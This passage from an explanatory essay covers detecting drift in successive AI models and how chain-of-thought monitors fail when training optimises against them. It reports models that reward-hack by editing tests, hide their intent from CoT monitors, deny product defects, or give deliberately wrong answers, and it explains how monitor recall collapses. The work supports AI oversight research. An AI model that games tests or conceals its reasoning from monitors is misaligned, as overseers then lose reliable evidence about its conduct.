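*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers from each. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% therefore takes about 23,500 answers from each model.

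A doubling is much easier to detect when the habit is common. UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests* calculates that telling 5% from 10% takes 582 observations per group, even with 90% power. A good record of the reference model also helps. If earlier data have already established its rate as 0.1%, the channel can detect a doubling with only about 9,900 answers from the new model.

These figures assume that the monitor makes no mistakes. If it instead misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the share of flagged answers rises only from 1.08% to 1.16% when the habit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the test needs about 278,000 answers from each model. False alarms cause most of the increase over an error-free monitor, because they outnumber bad answers about ten to one. If a person reads every flagged answer and correctly dismisses the false alarms, the test needs only about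 29,400 answers per model, of which the person reads fewer than 350.

A language model used as a monitor may also give a different verdict when it reads the same answer again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats a 5% rate of such changes as typical for judges built on Claude or Gemini. It calculates that detecting an increase of five percentage points over this rate takes about 185 items, and detecting an increase of three points takes 477.

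Collecting more answers from a model helps show whether that model has drifted, but it can't make up for having too few training runs when the question is whether a training recipe tends to cause drift. Random differences in training can decide whether a trait grows, so researchers need several runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit for 27 independent series of revisions to a harness, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools. Results varied so much between series that the study had an 80% chance or better of detecting an average change only if it was about 6.4 points or larger. Under the study's assumptions about noise, testing each version an unlimited number of times would lower that threshold only to 5.9 points.

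### Comparing with the first model

The praise habit in the earlier example doubles every round, so it soon becomes obvious in any comparison. A channel that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss slower drift. Suppose a model starts by flattering users in 2% of its answers, the rate rises by half a percentage point each round, and the channel checks 2,000 answers from each model. The table gives the approximate chance that a two-sided 5% test detects the rise.

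| Round | True rate | Chance of detection against the previous model | Chance of detection against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 16% | 53% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 14% | 83% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 13% | 96% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 12% | 99% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 11% | Over 99% |

By the sixth round, the model flatters users two and a half times as often as at the start. One of the six comparisons between a model and its predecessor will probably have raised an alarm by then. But the next comparison will usually detect no change, because the rate will again have risen by only half a point, so the alarm will seem like a fluke.

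Keeping a fixed reference requires saving the first model's answers along with the prompts and settings that produced them. If the channel gets a new monitor, it has to score the old answers too, or a change in the monitor may look like a change in the model.

### Adding up small changes

Each test of a new model against the first one adds another chance of a false alarm and ignores the answers from the models in between. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of all the data and has an alarm limit chosen for continuous use. SAS's *XCHART Statement* contrasts it with the Shewhart chart, where each point reflects only the current sample.

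Hospitals use CUSUM to monitor surgery and births, where bad outcomes are also rare. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst chooses an acceptable rate θ₀ and a higher rate θ₁ that the test should detect. The total starts at zero, and each answer updates it:

new total = max(0, old total + *W*)

*W* is ln(θ₁/θ₀) for a bad answer and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) for a good one. With θ₀ at 0.1% and θ₁ at 0.2%, a bad answer adds 0.69 and a good one subtracts 0.001, so it takes about 690 good answers to cancel a bad one. At the acceptable rate, one answer in 1,000 is bad on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but at the higher rate one in 500 is bad and the total climbs. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of good answers doesn't delay a later alarm.

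The alarm goes off when the total passes a set limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of 5 produces a false alarm about every 600,000 answers and takes about 11,000 answers to detect a doubling of the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the rate jumps to 1%, detection takes fewer than 1,000 answers on average. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but slows detection.

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied this kind of test to newborn babies with low Apgar scores, a quick measure of their condition after birth. There were 27 cases in a year, ten more than the baseline rate of 0.44% would predict, and the chart signalled periods when the rate was high. According to the study, a signal doesn't necessarily mean care has got worse, and the first step is to check the data. Similarly, a language model may seem to drift because its users have changed, so the channel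 should use the same prompts throughout or adjust for the mix of users.

The analyst also has to guess the size of the change. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) points out that the few charts available for monitoring time to failure usually require this guess too, and that a wrong guess can cause false alarms. θ₀ also has to stay fixed, or the drift will gradually become part of the test's baseline.

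### Warning signs before the scores fall

Some measurements might change before ordinary test scores do. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories and then, generation by generation, on a growing share of its own text. After each generation, Zhang used 2,000 fixed prompts to measure the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token. Entropy tends to fall as a model's text becomes less varied.

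Zhang treated a fall in entropy to below half its starting value as the main warning sign, and defined visible collapse as validation perplexity rising above five times its lowest value so far and never coming back down. The warning came before the collapse in all five runs, at a median of generation 4 compared with generation 6.

This lead depends partly on defining collapse as a fivefold rise in perplexity, and a developer would worry long before that. When Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an older and larger model, entropy started at 3.48, so the warning line was 1.74. Entropy first fell below that line in generation 4, reaching 1.25, but by then perplexity had already risen from a low of 23.0 to 50.1. A developer who watched only perplexity would have seen the problem just as soon.

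A more sensitive alarm could have gone off earlier, because entropy had been falling since the first generation, while perplexity was still improving. But it would also give more false alarms, and even the strict alarm gave one. In a run that mixed in 10% real text, entropy dipped to 1.69 and then recovered, while perplexity never rose above 34.0.

It is also unclear how much an early warning helps with repair. In one run, Zhang tried to restore models from different generations with a small amount of real text. The generation 4 model recovered slightly better than the generation 2 model, and repair became clearly harder only at generation 6, when collapse is usually visible. Zhang also prevented collapse by using entropy to control how much of its own text the model trained on. But a fixed share of 27% worked slightly better, with a final perplexity of 10.9 against 11.9. Zhang chose that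 share afterwards to match the average under entropy control, so a developer wouldn't have known it in advance. Entropy looks like a useful extra measurement, but the rate of false alarms is still unknown.

### A drift index and its sample

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm for AI systems that improve themselves in cycles. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four measures of change from the starting point, covering meaning (weight 0.38), the distribution of responses (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The researchers set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using 18 tasks, with three improvement cycles per task, and human judgements of drift.

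In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 63 tasks from each of three benchmarks, covering code, mathematics and truthfulness. It had up to 20 cycles to improve its answers, with a new prompt in each cycle. The paper doesn't describe any retraining, so its results apply only indirectly to training loops, though the index does use a fixed reference.

Sahoo and colleagues claim that 63 tasks per benchmark are enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power. For a before-and-after comparison on the same tasks, the usual two-sided formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3², or about 88 tasks. With 63, the power is about 66%, and the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is about 0.35 standard deviations, slightly larger than claimed.

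The sample is much too small to detect rare failures. The researchers found no violations of their rules in the 63 code tasks, but by the 3/*n* rule the true violation rate in such tasks could still be nearly 5%. Running up to 20 cycles per task doesn't make the sample 20 times larger, because successive revisions of the same answer are closely related.

The experiment also has problems that more tasks wouldn't solve. Every run used the safeguards, so the results can't show how much drift they prevented. The system stopped a run if the index passed the threshold, which helps explain why the average stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

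The index measures how much the answers have changed, but not whether the change is bad. Its average on the truthfulness tasks was 0.35, well below the threshold, yet separate checks found 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications. Individual answers may have scored higher, but the average did not reveal the problem.

### Drift that nobody thought to test for

A narrow test such as the fabrication check can be very good at detecting the problem it was designed for, but it may miss others entirely. An open-ended reader checks for a wider range of problems by comparing two models' answers and looking for any difference.

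Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built such a reader in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developing an idea from Pope's earlier research agenda. They group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another language model then reads this description and some new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits either model. The researchers keep a proposed difference only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

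Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a version of Llama 3. A fixed benchmark of the model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" showed almost no change, but the reader found that the edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so its effect had probably spread beyond the target fact. The benchmark could hardly have detected this, because it recorded nothing about the rest of the answer.

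The differences the reader can detect still depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 differences proposed from questions about personality passed the test. When the prompts instead asked the model to complete sentences, mostly about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 proposed differences passed, and these showed that its completions were slightly vaguer and less accurate.

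Counting 100,000 different words, instead of one chosen in advance, increases the required sample only a little over fourfold. If the channel divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the words, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in any given word takes about 103,000 answers from each model. Such a count could have picked up "goblin" without anyone suspecting it. The larger burden is sorting through the flagged words afterwards, because many words change in frequency for harmless reasons. A word count would also miss a habit such as being too confident about drug doses, which has no particular vocabulary.

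Open-ended readers are weakest at detecting rare behaviour. If a new behaviour appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, a sample of 20 answers has only a 2% chance of including it. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. A large, narrow test is better for rare but serious failures that someone can name.

An open-ended reader is more useful for finding common changes that nobody expected, and its findings can be used to design narrow tests. For example, if it suggests that a new model has become more confident about drug doses, the channel can test the old and new models on several thousand new questions about doses and count the unjustified claims each one makes.

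## What happens to a monitor when training optimises against it?

The sample sizes above hold only if a monitor's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, and training can change them. If developers put a monitor's verdict in the reward, training discourages the bad answers that the monitor flags but still rewards the ones it misses.

### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

OpenAI published the first clear demonstration in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues were training what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, rewarding it when its code passed a set of automatic tests. They used GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, to check each attempt for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. At first, the monitor's output did not affect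 the reward.

During training, the model found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers knew how many cases the monitor, GPT-4o, should have caught. GPT-4o's recall (the share of bad cases it flagged) was 60% when it read only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. For one of the hacks, access to the chain of thought raised recall from 40% to 93%. The text search confirmed 77% of the flags with the chain of thought and 81% without it, though some of the unconfirmed flags were for other hacks. GPT-4o also detected one of the two hacks before the researchers did.

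Baker and colleagues then added a monitor's judgement to the training reward. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but it now read only the CoT. They trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task and let it edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's edits. This measure of cheating didn't depend on the monitor.

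One version of the model was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, but it usually revealed its plan in its chain of thought, and by halfway through training GPT-4o caught almost every case. To earn reward, the other version had to pass the tests without GPT-4o flagging it. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first version, but it still cheated fairly often, and GPT-4o's recall fell to nearly zero.

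The researchers compared the two versions with GPT-4o also screening their answers, giving each model up to 32 attempts to produce one that GPT-4o accepted. At first, the version trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the other version and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted answers, while the other version's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, however, screening often left the other version, which cheated openly, with no accepted answer after 32 attempts.

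A monitor can stop working even as the total amount of cheating falls. Suppose it starts with a recall of 95%, so that it flags 950 of 1,000 cheating answers. Of these, training rewards only the 50 it misses. If each round of training doubles the ratio of missed to flagged cheating, like the praise habit in the earlier example, recall falls to 37% after five rounds and to under 2% after ten. Total cheating can fall throughout, because most of the original cheating was the kind the monitor flags. These numbers are illustrative, but recall falls whenever the ratio grows, however slowly.

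A developer who had only the monitor would see flags become rare and could easily conclude that the model had stopped cheating. Baker and colleagues could tell that it hadn't because they had built tasks where a program could check for cheating. If every task had such a check, a developer could train against the monitor for a while and stop before recall collapsed. Most real work has no such check, so they advise developers to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the CoT and keep it for monitoring. They call the resulting loss of performance or efficiency a "monitorability tax".

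The experiment used an easy form of cheating and a monitor that couldn't see the model's actions. A monitor that read the edits to the tests would have been much more likely to catch the cheating, and a model may struggle to carry out more complicated hacks without reasoning about them in writing. The near-zero recall therefore may not apply to other monitors. But the experiment shows that a reward can improve a model's behaviour and ruin the evidence about that behaviour in the same training run.

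### When a grader reads only the output

Keeping the monitor out of the reward may not be enough to protect the CoT, because developers still have to grade the model's output. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers in the MATS mentoring programme trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve text puzzles. The reward combined a score for the right answer with a penalty for something in the visible output, and no grader read the CoT.

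In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and it lost reward whenever its output used the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model can stop using a word and still reason about the idea.

In a test closer to real misconduct, the researchers made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model could earn the reward only by reading the answer from the checking program or altering that program. GPT-4.1-mini penalised outputs that talked about reading the program's code. The model kept reading the code but mentioned it less, in its CoT as well as its output. GPT-4.1-mini's score for such mentions in the CoT fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13 after 10,000 attempts, and to 0.05 in a run of 40,000. The penalty also lowered the share of puzzles the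 model passed, from 93.8% without it to 82.6% in the shorter runs and 87% in the longer one.

The researchers call this feedback spillover and suggest two causes. First, the same weights produce the CoT and the output, so a habit learned for the output can carry over to the CoT. Second, the model conditions its output on the CoT, so a CoT that avoids a subject makes the output more likely to avoid it too, and the update reinforces both.

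Using separate models for the CoT and the output removes the shared weights. In the detector puzzle this sometimes preserved the penalised word, but the results varied widely. The researchers also suggested changing the update. In the method they used, every part of the text receives the whole reward, so the change to the weights is proportional to

(*r*_task + *r*_penalty) × (*g*_CoT + *g*_output),

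where each *g* is the direction that makes that part of the text more likely. The proposed update is

*r*_task × *g*_CoT + (*r*_task + *r*_penalty) × *g*_output.

Training would then reward a CoT for helping with the task, but not for merely leading to an output that the grader scored highly. Habits learned in outputs could still spread to the CoT through shared weights, so the researchers would also use separate models for the two.

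Commenters on the note gave good reasons to doubt that the effect is as strong in larger models. A model this small may barely distinguish its chain of thought from its output. The cheating needed little reasoning, the model could earn reward only by cheating, and the researchers had designed the penalty to provoke concealment. Still, developers routinely grade outputs for tone and safety, so even a weak effect would matter if it were present throughout post-training.

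### When the language of the CoT drifts

The CoT can also become harder to read when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, because nothing then rewards the model for writing the CoT in ordinary English. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

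Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as its distance from human language. Let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that a human-language source would produce CoT *z* and answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability. Drift is the average over prompts of

Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) × ln[*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ÷ π(*z*, *y* | *x*)],

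with the sum running over all possible CoTs and answers. It is large when the model gives a very low probability to things people would write.

They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed body of text. They also prove that any cap on drift limits expected reward, because some looser cap would allow a higher one.

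The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and prompts, CoTs and answers have limited lengths.
- Human language, the fine-tuning data and every model give each possible text a probability above zero.
- The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the one in the training data and 0 otherwise. Those data give every answer some probability, and for no prompt do they make all answers equally likely.
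- In RLVR, expected reward never falls from one saved version of the model to the next. In fine-tuning, the model never gets worse at predicting the target text.

The theorem about unlimited drift covers any sequence of models whose reward doesn't fall, including sequences that no training method would produce. Real training runs don't improve at every step. Sullivan and Koller accept that RLVR makes drift possible but doesn't necessarily cause it.

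The theorem about reward also supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to. Suppose the human source gives the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same CoTs but gives the wrong answer only once in 100 attempts has a drift of about 0.14. If it gives the wrong answer once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The model's CoT remains as readable as a person's, and its drift grows only because it becomes more reliable.

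Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept human-like reasoning but answered correctly would be giving the words new meanings. That may be true of some very hard problems, but the theorem doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose by staying readable, and their experiments don't test this.

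The experiments address the more practical question of when RLVR makes a CoT harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school maths problems, with five RLVR runs and five runs of fine-tuning on written solutions per model. Three other models then read the first part of each CoT, without the question, and tried to guess the trained model's answer.

For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models' CoTs were harder to follow than the fine-tuned models', even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, counting cases where it gave the right answer and then kept writing. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve fewer than one in ten, so they had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new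 ways to solve problems. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one dataset and only one model that didn't drift, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting ability.

In a further experiment, separately trained copies of the same model read each other's CoTs. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained with RLVR understood each other less well than fine-tuned copies did. If this holds for larger models, a developer can't assume that another copy of a model trained on the same tasks will make a good monitor.

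Developers can penalise strange language directly. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's report that its R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that a penalty for doing so made the text more readable but lowered performance.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

How fluent or strange a CoT sounds is not a reliable guide to whether it contains the information a monitor needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) therefore uses three kinds of evaluation to measure whether a monitor can correctly answer a question about what a model did.

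| Kind | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers change | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem that has only a few known routes to the right answer | Whether the model used one of those routes |
| Outcome-property | Set a task where they can establish some fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding problem | Whether that fact is true |

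Their metric, g-mean², multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags every case scores 0, since its true negative rate is 0. A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. One that correctly classifies 99% of good cases and 99% of bad ones scores 0.98, however rare the bad cases are. The score can therefore be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates, whereas the share of flags that are correct would fall as misbehaviour became rarer.

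Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share, and proportionally fewer marks if it flags less. They multiply this adjusted sensitivity by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the intervention:

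g-mean² = adjusted TPR × √(TNR with hint × TNR without hint).

The adjustment is lenient. If the model in this example followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed, the hint caused 94% of the matching answers, but a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still receive a perfect score. In process tests, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model took the wrong route, so the researchers have no reliable negative cases and set the true negative rate to 1.

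To check whether the tests could detect damage, Guan and colleagues trained two models to have less informative CoTs. They rewarded one for CoTs that made its later actions hard to predict, and its overall score dropped sharply, mainly because its CoTs became much shorter. They penalised the other for mentioning three specific topics in its CoT, and its score fell slightly on only one of 13 evaluations. Averaging over many tests could easily hide damage from such narrow pressure, including pressure that developers apply by accident.

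The metric can also show a decline that isn't real. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues corrected a flaw in the intervention tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They had run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept the problem if the intervention seemed to have the expected effect. But an intervention with no effect will seem to have the expected one about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough and the other 40% to score the monitor.

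This explained an apparent loss of monitorability late in one training run, on a test of whether models deliberately give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The model had almost stopped giving deliberately wrong answers, so there was little left to detect. OpenAI released most of the datasets along with the correction, and promised to report monitorability in the system cards for its future frontier reasoning models.

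### From steady scores to Astra's decline

Measurements from 2025 were reasonably reassuring. Guan and colleagues found most models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer CoTs generally made monitoring easier. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the average monitorability score rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a CoT less monitorable. But two runs are too few to be conclusive, and the monitor was another OpenAI model, which may be better at interpreting CoTs from related models.

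OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from the system card, "a substantial decrease".

The size and even the direction of the change depend on what the monitor reads. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower than Sol at most CoT lengths when the monitor read only the CoT, and at most output lengths when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only actions and final answers. Part of that gain is real, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned a hint or a patient's opinion that had influenced them, but part came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

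OpenAI attributes most of the CoT decline to shorter CoTs, which more often left out the evidence the monitor needed or were almost empty. The gap largely closed on several tests when the researchers compared longer CoTs of similar length. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on a health test where the prompt included the patient's own diagnosis. In those two tests, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a reason that seemed independent of the intervention.

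The effect of length gives developers some control. Guan and colleagues found earlier that a smaller model, allowed to reason for longer, could roughly match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it used more compute in total. But length isn't the only factor. OpenAI also tests whether models can follow instructions about the form or content of their CoT, because a model that can do this might be able to make its reasoning look harmless. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

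The decline makes some of OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it, so if a monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45%, flags would halve even if the model behaved no better. Nothing in the system card suggests that recall on these tasks fell that far, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. But as in the 2025 experiment, flags alone can't show how much of the drop comes from better behaviour.

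OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to a grader that read the CoT, and the shorter CoTs could have many causes. The company says it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good conduct carries over to new situations. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts outside OpenAI told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for CoT monitorability.

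### Training a model to be monitorable

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) argues that the usual advice not to grade the CoT isn't enough to protect it, because training shapes the CoT even when nobody grades it, and training for correct answers gives a model no reason to include information that only a monitor needs. The paper proposes an extra stage of training that makes the CoT more informative about the output. The reward doesn't include any monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor misses.

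Their reward estimates mutual information, which here means how much the CoT reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt, the model writes several CoTs, each followed by an output. The reward for one of these pairs is

(1 ÷ length of output) × ln[probability of the output given its own CoT ÷ average probability of the output given each sampled CoT].

Suppose there are four CoTs, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the logarithm would be zero, because reading its CoT wouldn't help predict it. The method concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the CoTs, so the model can't get more reward by improving the ones that are already clear.

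A CoT could also become more informative without helping anyone if the model gave ordinary phrases private meanings. The CoT would then predict the model's output very well, but only for a reader who knew those meanings. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's outputs can move from the starting model's outputs after the same CoT, as measured by χ² divergence. This discourages new meanings but still lets the model write different CoTs.

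They tested the method on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Model | Hacks | Genuine solutions | Recall on hacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
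| Information reward with the χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the monitor's recall on hidden-test failures rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose by only one percentage point. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, but there were far fewer of them, so the number it missed fell from about 850 to about 170 in every 1,000 answers.

Without the limit, recall was higher and so was g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36, so the worse model would have ranked higher on this single monitorability score. Only about one flag in four would have been correct without the limit, compared with nearly four in five with it. More than two-thirds of the answers from the model without the limit were neither hacks nor genuine solutions, which suggests that it often failed even the visible tests.

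Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model does the same thing but now discloses it in its CoT, from replacement, where the model reasons and therefore acts differently. They found that the rise in genuine solutions came mostly from replacement, because the model's new CoTs would have led it to correct code even before the extra training. This change is welcome, but it makes the result a less direct test of whether the method can expose a model that keeps misbehaving. The higher recall on the remaining hacks suggests that some revelation occurred as well.

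The method also helped with other kinds of damage. Training GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, to use shorter CoTs had lowered its monitorability on science questions. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which the extra training hadn't covered, it recovered only 24%. In a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects, the method cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations and raised recall on the remaining denials from 39.5% to 93.1%.

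The researchers then applied the method to models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from part of the CoT whether the model would give an unsafe answer. On one of these, HarmBench, a small monitor's balanced accuracy (its average success rate on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. In some other tests, the CoTs became about twice as long, so the method can require more computing time.

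Anwar and colleagues want training that doesn't make a model better at manipulating its CoT, but they say no training objective can guarantee this. A model might learn to write CoTs that look easy to monitor and still keep the ability to hide its reasoning when it matters. Leaving the monitor out of the reward makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The information score is now also a training target, so it can't serve as independent evidence that a model is easy to monitor. A developer would need separate tests for that, and if the developer uses those tests to choose which model to keep, they too begin to shape the models. Anwar and colleagues worked mostly with models they had deliberately made worse. They haven't yet shown that the method works on monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or that its gains last through further training.

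## Does choosing between models by a monitor's verdict wear the monitor out?

A developer can keep a monitor out of the reward and still use its verdicts to choose between finished models. This puts much less optimisation pressure on the monitor than training on its verdicts does, because reinforcement learning may use a verdict on every answer, while choosing among ten models uses only ten. But the choice still favours models that pass the monitor, and developers can learn from each rejection what the monitor flags.

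### Rejecting failures instead of penalising them

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using a misalignment detector to reject models is very different from training models against it. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that reliably does what its developers intend), and 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model with it, and tests the model only once training is finished. If the model fails, the developer starts again with another random idea.

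Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 produce an aligned model, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce a misaligned model, and 90 of those pass too, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.

The second factor is called the likelihood ratio. Only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 attempts per pass on average, which is expensive if each attempt is a full training run.

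Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test could pass it after a small change to its weights. Training would probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Almost every model would then pass, and only about 10% would be aligned.

He compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you stop people in the street and ask them to translate a French sentence, most of those who can will speak French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first person to see it will look up the translation.

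The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule as long as the attempts are independent and the test's error rates stay the same. The 10% figure is a conjecture about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step, and MacDermott says it isn't quite a mathematical question. A penalty could also change how often training produces an aligned model. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalty ruined the monitor but also reduced cheating.

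MacDermott accepts that rejecting models that fail a test helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Using several detectors whose mistakes are independent could improve on this.

### When the attempts share the same flaw

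Training ideas may succeed or fail together, because the same people thought of them or because alignment turns out to be easy or hard in general. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of being aligned, and passing the monitor still raises that chance to 50%.

A model that passes on the second attempt is much less likely to be aligned than one that passes on the first, because the first failure is evidence that the ideas don't work. Its chance of being aligned is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work. Averaged over all numbers of attempts, the chance that the accepted model is aligned is 10%, so retrying has achieved nothing.

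Real training ideas probably lie between these extremes. Ten runs that differ only in a few settings are much closer to one attempt than to ten. The developer should therefore record every failure and be suspicious of a pass that follows many failures.

Real attempts also differ from random draws because developers learn from the results. If a model fails, they may look at the failed answers, change the training data and try again. They also tend to keep the model with the best score rather than the first one to score above a threshold. MacDermott acknowledges both differences, but argues that choosing models by their scores on held-out data still causes much less trouble than training on those scores.

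### What adaptive questions do to a test

Statisticians study the effect of this learning under the name adaptive data analysis. An analysis is adaptive if earlier results from a dataset help determine what is computed from it next.

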